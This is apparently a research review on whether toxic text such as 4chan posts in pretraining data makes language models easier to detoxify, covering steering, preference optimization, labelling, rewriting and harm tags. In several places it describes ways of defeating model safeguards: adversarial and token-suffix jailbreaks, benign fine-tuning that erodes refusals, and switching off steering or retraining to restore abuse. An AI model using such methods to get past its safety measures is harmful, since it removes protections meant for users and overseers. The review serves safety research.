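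Suppose toxicity, French and cookery are drawn as lines through the centre of a sheet of paper. If the lines are evenly spread, each pair is 60 degrees apart and overlaps by 0.5. Shifting the model 8 units along the toxicity line also moves it 4 units along each of the others, so making it politer could change how much French it writes. If French and cookery are only 30 degrees apart and toxicity is 75 degrees from both, toxicity overlaps with each by just 0.26, and the same shift moves the model about 2 units along each. But French and cookery now overlap by 0.87, so a developer could hardly adjust one without the other.

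Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here *v*ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of concept *i*, and the product of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. The formula ignores the cosine's sign because a concept that points in the opposite direction from toxicity, as courtesy might, is just as hard to separate from it as one that points the same way.

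However *N* concepts are arranged in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot fall below √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). For three concepts in two dimensions, this limit is 0.5, which the evenly spread lines achieve. For 12 concepts in four dimensions, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43. No arrangement of 12 lines gets that low, because every pair would have to be at the same angle, and at most six lines in four dimensions can meet that condition. The best arrangement of 12 has a largest entanglement of 0.5.

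### A rare pattern in a toy corpus

To find out which concepts become entangled, Li, Chen and colleagues trained tiny models with only four numbers in their main stream of activations. The training text came from three generators, each of which repeated the same four symbols in its own order, such as A, B, C, D or A, C, B, D. Each generator produced four distinct sequences, so the models had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. The researchers then reduced one generator's share of the text by varying amounts and trained ten models on each version of the corpus.

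The generator's patterns were most entangled when its output was scarcest. As the researchers added more of it, their entanglement dropped sharply towards about 0.8, the average for the other patterns. That average is far above the 0.43 limit, so the models did not arrange the patterns well even with plenty of data. The experiment supports the claim that a rare concept shares directions with more common ones, but it gives no sign that a concept can become less entangled than the rest if it is common enough.

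Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for facts in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. A model was more likely to represent a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, as a simple linear pattern if the paired names often appeared together in its pretraining data. The connection was close enough that the researchers could use a model's representations to estimate how often terms occurred in its training data, even when they had fitted their method on a different model with a different corpus.

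If the same holds for toxicity, a model that has seen little abuse because its corpus was filtered may have a toxicity direction that overlaps heavily with directions for other things. Strongly suppressing toxicity would then damage those things too. But a real model is much less crowded than the toy. The arrangement that fits 12 lines into four dimensions with a largest overlap of 0.5 has a counterpart in 1,024 dimensions that fits over half a million lines with no overlap above about 0.03. Lack of space alone therefore need not make the toxicity direction overlap heavily with others. Training may still cause such overlap, for instance because abusive pages in the corpus tend to be about the same few subjects, but the toy experiment does not test that.

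### Twelve models and one forum

For the main experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues used the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, and the toxic text came from a published collection of three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. The researchers kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. The percentages are approximate, since the 4chan text in the largest corpus equals 28% of the C4 text and 22% of the total.

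Li, Chen and colleagues trained two models on each mixture from different random starting points, which Longpre and colleagues could not afford to do. Each of the 12 runs took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Li, Chen and colleagues say they do not recommend a 4chan share as high as 25%, and included it only to be sure of finding the best share.

Adding 4chan posts barely changed the models' general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would score about 25%, models trained with no 4chan data scored 31.2%, those with 10% scored 32.1%, those with 20% scored 32.8%, and those with 25% scored 31.4%. The models in this comparison were trained on the same total number of tokens, so those with more 4chan data had less clean text. The average over eight other tests was 51% or 52% for every mixture.

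### Reading toxicity from the activations

Olmo-1B has 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which collect information from earlier parts of the text. Li, Chen and colleagues ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through the model and recorded the activations of all 384 heads at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the statements to predict whether human annotators had called a statement toxic, then tested it on the rest.

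Suppose a head's activations were only two numbers. Each statement would be a dot on a graph, and the probe would be the straight line that best separates toxic dots from harmless ones. The head's toxicity direction would be the direction at right angles to that line.

Average accuracy across the heads was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none, by 0.67 to 1.18 points at 95% confidence. The gain is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the best heads. The interval seems to treat the heads as independent, although all the heads in a model learned from the same text, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

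The model got better at recognising toxic text even though nobody had explained the posts to it. In the Polish experiment on hate speech, people who read hateful comments without any explanation became less sensitive to them. Training penalised the model for every poor prediction, which kept pushing it to distinguish one kind of text from another, and the Polish participants had no similar pressure.

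Li, Chen and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens in each model's vocabulary closest to its toxicity direction. By their count, about 6 were toxic in the model trained without 4chan and about 11 in the model trained with it, which they take as a sign of better understanding. But the second list includes "Jew" and "Jews", which are ordinary names for a group of people. On a board full of antisemitism, those words are good predictors of abuse, so the model may have learned the same shortcut as the classifiers that score "gay" as toxic. Steering this model away from toxicity could also steer it away from mentioning Jews.

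### Steering thirty attention heads

To steer a model, Li, Chen and colleagues chose its 30 most accurate heads and shifted their activations in the non-toxic direction at each new token. The parameters stay the same, so a developer can adjust the strength of the shift or turn it off. The researchers tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12. They also tried a much simpler correction, a standing instruction to be respectful and unbiased.

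The researchers gave each model 3,000 openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished passages that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text.

| Correction | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
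|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. Weak steering cut the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by two thirds and barely affected its loss, but cut the clean model's score by only an eighth. Strong steering cut the 4chan model's score almost to zero.

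Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more. Its loss rose by 0.61, so it gave the correct next token about 46% less probability on average, compared with about 24% less for the clean model. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, the same steering strength should have damaged its general ability less. Li, Chen and colleagues write that adding 4chan made toxicity less entangled, but in the Olmo models they measured probe accuracy, not how much toxicity overlapped with other concepts. Probes may be more accurate for other reasons, such as a larger gap between toxic and harmless text along the same direction.

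The fairest comparison is between settings with about the same loss. On ToxiGen, the medium-steered 4chan model scored 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, while the strongly steered clean model scored 19.82 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same two settings scored 14.28 and 13.33, so the 4chan model had no advantage, though it had a modest one with weak steering. The probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, which may explain why steering worked so much better on ToxiGen prompts.

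The instruction needed no probe and had almost no effect on loss. It lowered the 4chan model's RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.08 to 24.84 but barely changed the clean model's score. Like the steering results, but with a simpler method, this suggests that a model with some 4chan in its training data is easier to correct. It also fits the argument that a model needs some exposure to disrespectful text before it can follow an instruction to avoid disrespect.

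The researchers also attacked strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model. Those figures are about 1.5 standard errors apart, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Fine-tuning, preferences and the ten percent optimum

Commercial developers rely more on fine-tuning than on steering, so Li, Chen and colleagues also tried two fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimization trains it on pairs of answers to the same question, raising the probability of the answer a judge preferred relative to the one the judge rejected.

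| Share of 4chan | Supervised, ToxiGen | Supervised, RealToxicityPrompts | Preference, ToxiGen | Preference, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Adding 4chan posts made almost no difference after supervised fine-tuning. After preference optimization, the models trained with 10% 4chan data scored 27.45 on ToxiGen, against 38.86 for the clean models, and less than half as much as the clean models on RealToxicityPrompts. Their loss was 2.73, against 2.71 for the clean models. This is the most persuasive result in the experiment, because the 4chan models were far less toxic on both tests with hardly any extra loss, and developers actually use preference optimization.

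Only preference optimization helped, possibly because it trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, while supervised fine-tuning uses only good ones. A model that can represent the difference between the two answers might learn more from comparing them. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

At every steering strength, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then climbed again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. The researchers call 10% the "sweet spot" for models and corpora of this size and tell developers to find their own by experiment. They do not explain the rebound. Past some point, extra posts may increase a model's tendency to produce abuse more than its ability to recognize it, so the same amount of steering has more to suppress.

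The data support an optimal share of 4chan posts of roughly 10% to 15% after fine-tuning, not a more exact figure, because the experiment used two training runs for each mixture and tested shares in steps of five points. On ToxiGen, 15% was best after either kind of fine-tuning, but the gap between 10% and 15% was less than a point. Much of the benefit of preference optimization had already appeared at 5%.

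### What else came with the posts

Li, Chen and colleagues claim to give a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic text. In their conclusion, they more cautiously recommend that developers treat the choice of data as an empirical question. The experiment supports this recommendation better than it supports the claim of a definitive answer.

4chan posts differ from C4 in more than toxicity. They are mostly short, argumentative replies about politics, full of slang and sarcasm. Training on more arguments and informal English might improve a model's recognition of abuse even if the posts were polite. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) found that text rewritten by a language model to remove offensive content is still diverse and informative enough to be worth training on, so toxic text contains useful material apart from its toxicity. A better control would add the same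 amount of inoffensive posts from another political forum. If the corrected models improved just as much, toxicity would not be the cause.

Only Perspective rated what the models wrote, so every score in both tables depends on it. The finding about recognition does not, because people labelled the statements for the probes. A steered model would probably get a better score if it never mentioned Jews or gay people. Strong steering also made the 4chan model much worse at English, and there is no reason for Perspective to rate garbled sentences as toxic. Welbl and colleagues had people check their models' output, but Li, Chen and colleagues do not report doing so.

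The models are also very small. If a thousandth of the corpus for Reflection's Beam were abuse that the filters had missed, it would contain about 24 billion toxic tokens, ten times as many as the 10% models saw. Whether that would be enough depends on whether a model needs a certain number of toxic examples or a certain share of them, which the experiment can't determine. Larger models may be easier to steer anyway. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested steering on 23 simple concepts in five models of different sizes from one family. It worked for 5 of the concepts in the smallest model and 9 in the two largest.

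Billa also found that a probe can read a concept from activations at a layer where steering has no effect. In one model with two billion parameters, a flexible probe recovered the answers to all the geography questions, but the model's own output step recovered only 28% of them from the same activations. Simple steering works when a concept's direction lines up with the words the model is about to write. Li, Chen and colleagues treat it as natural to infer from a more accurate probe that the model is easier to steer. Billa's results weaken that inference, although he tested concepts such as continents and odd or even numbers, not toxicity.

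The design also differs from developers' usual choice of which pages to delete from a web crawl. Li, Chen and colleagues added posts from 4chan, one of the most abusive sites on the internet, to a corpus that had already been filtered. A filter deletes pages like the bus driver's, where the insult comes with an explanation, along with raw abuse. Since only a few percent of web pages are toxic, a developer who stopped filtering would end up closer to the 5% models than the 10% ones.

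AI companies still filter training data. Reflection AI removed harmful material from Beam's pretraining data, then trained one copy of the pretrained model for ability and another for safety, and combined what the two had learned in the final model. If Li, Chen and colleagues are right, the safety training might have worked better if the company had left more of that material in. Reflection has not published a comparison that would settle the question.

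Adding 4chan posts may also work against the experiment's own motive. If post-training only bypasses a model's ability to write abuse, a model trained on 4chan keeps a stronger version of that ability. Anyone who downloads a steered model can switch the steering off, and the uncorrected model scored 46.08 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.15 for the clean model. Preference optimization is harder to remove because it changes the parameters, but further fine-tuning might undo it. Li, Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their corrected models again to see how much abuse came back.

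### Recognizing harm and producing it

The recipe works only if a model can know a lot about abuse without writing it. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the 4chan experiment, later helped test that assumption. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for parameters that models need to give harmful answers but not to do ordinary tasks.

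The researchers first disabled a model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful requests. For each parameter, they estimated how much worse the model would become at producing those answers if the parameter were zero. They did the same for harmless tasks, then set to zero only the parameters that mattered for the harmful answers and not for the harmless tasks. These were between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

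The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers prevented them from refusing. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Altering parameters that the team had found using examples of malware also reduced hate speech, so different kinds of harmful answer depend on some of the same parameters. But the altered models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about money. Training them on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that the knowledge had survived.

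Orgad and colleagues found that the separation between recognizing harmful content and producing it was weak in base models and stronger after safety training. In a series of checkpoints from Olmo 3, a later relative of Li, Chen and colleagues' model, they could impair harmful answers independently of refusal only from the preference-optimization stage onwards, and not after supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference optimization also helped in the 4chan experiment, while supervised fine-tuning did not. The two results may have a common cause, but Orgad and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data. If post-training is mainly responsible for the separation, it might also produce it in a model trained on filtered data, but nobody has yet run an experiment that varies the pretraining data and measures the separation.

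Other studies also separate recognizing harm from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined activations at two positions in a prompt. At the end of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, on the fixed markers that follow every request, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Deleting those markers lowered one model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 59%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) similarly notes that a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

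*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) found that early layers detected harmful prompts and late layers produced the harmful text. That text came mostly from the blocks that process each token's activations separately, not from the attention heads. Li, Chen and colleagues steered only attention heads, so they may have changed the information reaching those blocks without changing the blocks themselves, though the two studies used different models and different kinds of harm.

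*IF-GUIDE* took nearly the opposite approach to adding toxic text, penalising a model during training for predicting toxic tokens. Its untreated billion-parameter model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 59% of openings. Replacing toxic documents with clean text lowered this to 36%, preference optimization to 43%, and the penalty to 6.5%, though the penalty also raised perplexity by about a fifth. So a developer can get very low toxicity without adding toxic text to the training data, and on this evidence filtering alone reduces toxicity more than preference optimization alone.

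The same team had reported that its models contain no representation of toxicity, but one of its own tests is evidence against taking that literally. The researchers used the average difference between the model's activations on toxic and harmless prompts as a steering direction. Adding it had no effect on the penalised model, but subtracting it made the model write toxic text for every opening. So although the model almost never wrote abuse unprompted, it still had an internal direction that controlled whether it did. The penalty had apparently exposed the model to toxicity by teaching it what to avoid.

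### Support, and a result in the other direction

No direct replication of the 4chan experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, and nobody has published a version with a modern-sized model. The nearest support comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies what models learn from text about AI systems. It interprets its results as consistent with the view that models need some toxic text to represent bad output well. But it used a different kind of text, so it is not a second test of the 10% figure.

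Rathi and Radford cite the same view but report the opposite for medical knowledge. After they filtered medicine out of the pretraining data, their models learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered text. Both findings can hold if the tasks require different knowledge. To refuse a medical question, a model only needs to recognize the subject, and medical vocabulary may be easy to recognize because it is unfamiliar. Keeping an insult out of an otherwise ordinary sentence requires knowing which words would be insulting there, and to whom.

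## Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it, and when to introduce it

Li, Chen and colleagues added 4chan posts to their corpus unchanged, without marking them as abusive. Developers who want to keep harmful text can also label it, or rewrite it to keep the information and explain the harm. Researchers call this kind of rewriting recontextualization. Labelling takes little more compute than filtering, because a classifier has to score the whole corpus either way. Rewriting takes much more, because a language model has to write every replacement.

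### Labels instead of deletions

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested labeling toxic text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models with 124 million parameters. A classifier scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, and the researchers put one marker before acceptable sentences and another before toxic ones. In this method, known as conditional pretraining, the model learns what kind of text tends to follow each marker. To get clean output, a developer starts the model off with the marker for acceptable text.

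When the models wrote without a prompt, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for the model with labels. The filtered model had the second-lowest score, but it was weaker at ordinary language tasks. The labelled model did about as well on those tasks as the model with ordinary pretraining.

Korbak and colleagues also tested when to introduce labels, by switching ordinary models to labelled text after 50% or 90% of their training. Both models wrote more toxic text than one trained with labels from the start, and the model that switched at 90% wrote the most. They concluded that developers should teach good behaviour from the start instead of letting a model learn bad behaviour and then trying to remove it. But the models that switched later also read less labelled text, which could explain the results instead of the timing.

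In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia (2023) put an English sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before nearly a third of their training samples, and a matching warning before most of the 4% that Perspective scored as toxic. When they put the non-toxic label before every prompt in the standard test of toxic generation, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell by 61%, to 0.14. Replacing the toxic training samples with clean ones instead lowered it by only 17%.

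Most of the 61% improvement depended on the label in the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who put the toxic label in the prompt would get toxic text.

Their tests of recognition are some evidence against the view that a model needs toxic text to identify it. The model with clean replacements improved by 2.5% at detecting offensive and biased remarks, and the labelled model by 1.3%. But the filter left plenty of milder abuse in the corpus. When the researchers deleted toxic documents without replacing them, a small model lost 8% on the same tests. That is a surprisingly large drop for a filter that removed 2.5% of the documents, since performance fell by less than 2% when Longpre and colleagues removed a quarter of C4. Part of the drop may be due to chance.

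A later method needs no label in the prompt. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, changed the training loss so that the model reads toxic tokens but is trained to predict only the harmless tokens around them. On the bus driver's page, a model wouldn't be trained to predict the passenger's insult, but it would be trained to predict the driver's explanation of why one word hurt, which is hard to do without some understanding of the insult. Wang and colleagues report that their models became better at recognizing toxic text without writing more of it. The method should help most where the text after the abuse comments on it, and less on a 4chan thread, where more abuse usually follows.

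### From safety scores to moral education

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, labelling and rewriting, and compared this approach to the way children grow up. Adults first give children only safe material, and later introduce subjects such as violence and discrimination in a classroom, where a teacher can explain them. Children also learn to recognize hostile situations and refuse to take part. This is close to Locke's advice to reveal the world's vices gradually.

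The researchers first scored web pages for safety from 0 to 5 using a rubric. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages, then used that sample to train a small classifier. This classifier and a larger language model each scored every page in the corpus, and the researchers kept the higher score because they would rather flag a harmless page by mistake than miss a harmful one.

| Score | Typical content | What the researchers did with it |
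|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept it |
| 1 to 3 | From mild swearing and amateur financial advice to stereotypes and moderate violence | Rewrote it with explanations |
| 4 to 5 | Slurs, extremism, threats, instructions for crimes | Turned it into refusals and moral lessons |

The rubric covers much more than toxicity. A brief mention of a controversial political or religious belief is enough for a score of 2. The scorers also made mistakes. One candidate model gave a 4 to a student's page about motorised sunglasses because it misclassified a joke about the sun consuming the earth as suggesting self-harm. Another gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, supposedly for illegal activity. The researchers rejected both models, but the pair they chose also tended to score harmless pages too high.

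The researchers used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3. It produced about 100 billion tokens in a dozen formats, including podcasts, textbook chapters, talks and conversations between friends, mostly for readers of middle-school age. Early prompts produced bland summaries that left out important details. The researchers got better results when they asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud. They told the model to keep every idea, explain why each sensitive one was sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context, and reminded it that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing".

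Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The researchers then had Llama rewrite these dialogues as articles in the style of an educational website, keeping the moral principle but not the conversation.

### The postcard from Duluth

One example page in Maini and colleagues' paper comes from an online picture gallery. According to its caption, the picture shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two of the Black victims still hanging and the third on the ground. The caption adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rest of the page is a copyright notice, a count of zero comments and an invitation to post one.

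In the rewritten version, a child tells a parent about an old postcard of people hanging from trees and asks what was going on. The parent says the picture is very sad, that some people in the country once did very hurtful things to others, and that these were called lynchings. When the child asks why anyone would do that, the parent explains that it often had to do with racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

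The new version makes a moral judgement that the caption lacked, and drops the clutter. But its opening exchange leaves out the place, the date, the number of victims and the fact that they were Black. It also leaves out the souvenirs, which are the most shocking detail on the page and the best evidence of how many people approved. Later lines may restore some of these details. The new version also mistakenly adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention. The mob in Duluth hanged the three men from a lamppost. As with Bowdler's "together", a reader who has only the new text can't tell that anything is missing or wrong.

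The original caption does not encourage anyone to do anything, so Mendu and colleagues would probably have classed it as topical rather than toxic. A developer could have left it alone, or kept the facts and added a paragraph of explanation.

Toxic language is harder to rewrite in this way than history is. Because every sentence must be safe out of context, it is difficult to quote an insult, even to explain why it is one. A model that reads only the rewritten pages learns that slurs exist and hurt people, but may seldom see one in use. Like the school lessons on sexual abuse, and unlike McGuire's inoculation, the method describes the harm without exposing the learner to it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes an even milder kind of rewriting, which finds and rewords the toxic parts of a text while keeping its meaning. Training GPT2-XL on the reworded corpus cut its probability of toxic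 output from 0.42 to 0.18. But this method removes the insults without explaining why they were insulting.

### Marking what remains

Maini and colleagues also inserted a marker called a harm tag, only into text that their classifiers had scored as unsafe. The tags appeared at random positions, about one for every 20 tokens. Because the model had to predict the tags like any other token, it learned to expect them where the surrounding text was harmful. The probability it assigns to a tag therefore works as a built-in harm detector.

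A decoding method called Safe Beam Search uses this detector while the model writes. Suppose the model has four possible continuations, with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, and the chance of a harm tag coming next is 30%, 2%, 25% and 1% respectively. Ordinary search would favour the 40% continuation. Safe Beam Search first discards the half with the highest chance of a tag, here the 40% and 20% continuations, and then favours the 25% one. The real procedure repeats this at every token with more candidates. Because it always discards half, it still chooses a harmful candidate if all of them are harmful.

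The model's ability to recognize harm directly helps prevent harmful output here, because without it the model would put the tags in the wrong places. But like any output filter, this one is easy to switch off in a downloaded model.

### What each step added

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Nearly every model then refused nearly everything it should, including the one pretrained on raw web text. Next, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. The fine-tuning undid much of the safety training.

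| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Harm tags added, with tag-guided decoding | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Moral education brought the smallest gain in Maini and colleagues' figures, although they write that it brought the largest. The rate in its row is low mainly because that model also had everything in the rows above. The order matters too, since later additions have less left to improve. Moral education might have looked more effective if the researchers had added it before the refusal dialogues that it retells.

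The harm tags and the decoding method together made the largest difference. Introducing the tags during pretraining seems to be essential, because a model that saw them only during fine-tuning had an attack success rate of about 30% after the mathematics training.

The first three rows roughly match McGuire's comparison of no exposure, raw exposure and explained exposure. As in his experiment, explained exposure did best. No exposure gave the highest attack success rate. Maini and colleagues infer that a model trained without any unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

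That inference is uncertain for three reasons. A filter that keeps only pages scoring 0 removes swearing, political controversy and unqualified medical advice along with hatred, so the result may not apply to an ordinary toxicity filter. The raw-text model was also trained on the worst pages, those scoring 4 and 5, while the model with rewritten pages was not trained on any version of them. And a gap of five points between two training runs may be partly chance. The ten-point fall from adding rewritten pages is stronger evidence than the five-point rise from filtering.

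Most of the harmful requests in these tests are for help with things like malware or fraud, so a model that refuses them may still write insults or fail to recognize one.

The safety measures had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the model trained on raw text, 42.7% for the filtered one, 43.5% with rewritten pages, and 42.9% when refusals and moral education were added to those. These averages show no sign of the serious loss of knowledge that Maini and colleagues warn is a risk of training only on safe pages. Their corpus was largely educational web pages and material on mathematics and programming, so a safety filter may have had little of value to remove.

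They also tested the models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found that safety pretraining did not make them refuse more often. Their introduction, however, mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from unnecessary refusals.

### Starting after 0, 20 or 60 percent

Despite the comparison with childhood, Maini and colleagues mixed all these kinds of text together from the start of training, so their models never had a sheltered period followed by explanation. Most of the same team tested that arrangement a year later in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each, starting with pages that scored 0 and adding the treated material (rewritten pages, refusals and, in some models, tagged text) after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Another model never received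 the treated material.

They tested the models with ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, and with tag-guided decoding. One test used a jailbreak that appends a string of tokens to the prompt. An automatic search finds the string most likely to make the model begin its answer with "Sure", and the result is usually meaningless to a reader. The table shows which starting points gave the safest model.

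| Test | Ordinary sampling | Tag-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Jailbreak with added tokens | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. This agrees with the 43.8% in the earlier experiment, but the two studies aren't independent because they share a team, a model size and most of their data.

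Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning general language first, so that safety material can build on stable concepts. If the material arrives too early, the model might learn shallow rules, such as refusing whenever a certain word appears. They also hypothesize that harm tags benefit from an early start, because the decoding method needs reliable estimates of where a tag belongs, and more training improves those estimates. The jailbreak result doesn't fit these hypotheses neatly, since an early start should have helped tag-guided decoding there as well.

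Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on models' activations for 500 safe and 500 unsafe pages. The earlier in training the treated material began, the better the probes could tell the two kinds of page apart. Starting early helped more in models with harm tags, which is unsurprising because predicting the tags is practice in making the same distinction.

An early start did not reduce general ability.

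| Treated text begins after | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

Most of the gap between the 0% model and the never-exposed one comes from TriviaQA, where the early start doubled the score. The rewritten pages may have preserved facts that a filter would have removed. But in the earlier experiment, the filtered model scored 34.6% on TriviaQA and the model with all the rewritten material scored 33.3%, so the advantage may not be reliable. Scores on the other five tests were close, and some were hardly better than guessing.

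### Timing or quantity

If treated text made up the same share of the mixture whenever it was included, the model that started training on it 60% of the way through saw only 40% as much of it as the model that trained on it from the start. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that safety did not improve steadily with the amount of treated text, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

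That means more treated text isn't always better, but there could still be a best amount. Li, Chen and colleagues found a best amount for 4chan posts without varying the timing. If there is also a best amount of treated text, starting after 20% or 60% could work best because it supplies about that much. A better test would give every model the same amount of treated text at different times.

The study also had no model trained on raw, unmarked harmful pages. It shows that models benefited from some contact with rewritten or tagged harmful text, but not whether the raw text would have worked as well. It didn't test gradual exposure either, because the treated material was introduced all at once, from the mildest subjects to the worst. Each run occupied 32 Nvidia H100 processors for about a week, which left little scope for repeating runs to measure chance differences.

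*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites the timing study as evidence that earlier safety interventions make models more robust. The study's results support this for tag-guided decoding in most tests. With ordinary sampling, however, the base models that started the interventions late did better than the one that started them immediately.

### The last thing a model reads

Other researchers have since held the quantity fixed and varied the timing. *Alignment Pretraining* tested models trained on 500 million tokens about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, added either in the last 9% of base model training or in the final 1%. Adding the text late changed the base models' behaviour more than spreading it throughout pretraining. After post-training the order reversed, and models given positive examples throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, against 15.2% for those given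 them at the very end. The difference is small, and the results mainly suggest that a developer can add such text late without losing much of the benefit.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a more direct test in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a model with about a billion parameters that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained each of several copies on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. One copy got ordinary web pages. Another got safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then trained them further by preference optimization, using examples that rewarded helpfulness and were unrelated to safety.

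The refusal rate then fell by 32 points in the copy that had been trained on web pages and by 24 points in the copy that had been trained on safety text. A copy that had been trained on general writing about rules and values for AI gained no consistent protection, although that writing contained more explicit refusal language. In *Safety Pretraining*, the moral articles, which keep the principle but drop the particular request, also added less than the other material. Both results suggest that models learn more from worked cases than from principles.

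Lu and colleagues then trained two copies of the model on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, refusals fell by an average of 21 points over three tests. When it came first, they fell by 36, about as much as if the model had never been trained on it. The web text that followed seems to have undone the effect of the safety text, whereas Plato and Locke both thought that the earliest impressions last longest.

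This does not contradict the results of Sam and colleagues. In their experiments, once the treated material was introduced, it continued to the end of pretraining. Starting early may be harmless, or even useful, as long as the explanations continue.

The protection also depended on the proportion of safety text. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equalled 1% of the model's earlier training data, and 3.0 points at 0.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. It almost disappeared in a model already trained on four trillion tokens. For a model like Reflection's Beam, 1% would be 238 billion tokens, more than twice as much text as Maini and colleagues rewrote with Llama.

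The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, and it scored about a point lower on general ability. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety text preserved the model's habit of refusing but did not noticeably improve its choice of which requests to refuse.

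## Filtering other kinds of text: weapons knowledge and stories about hostile AI

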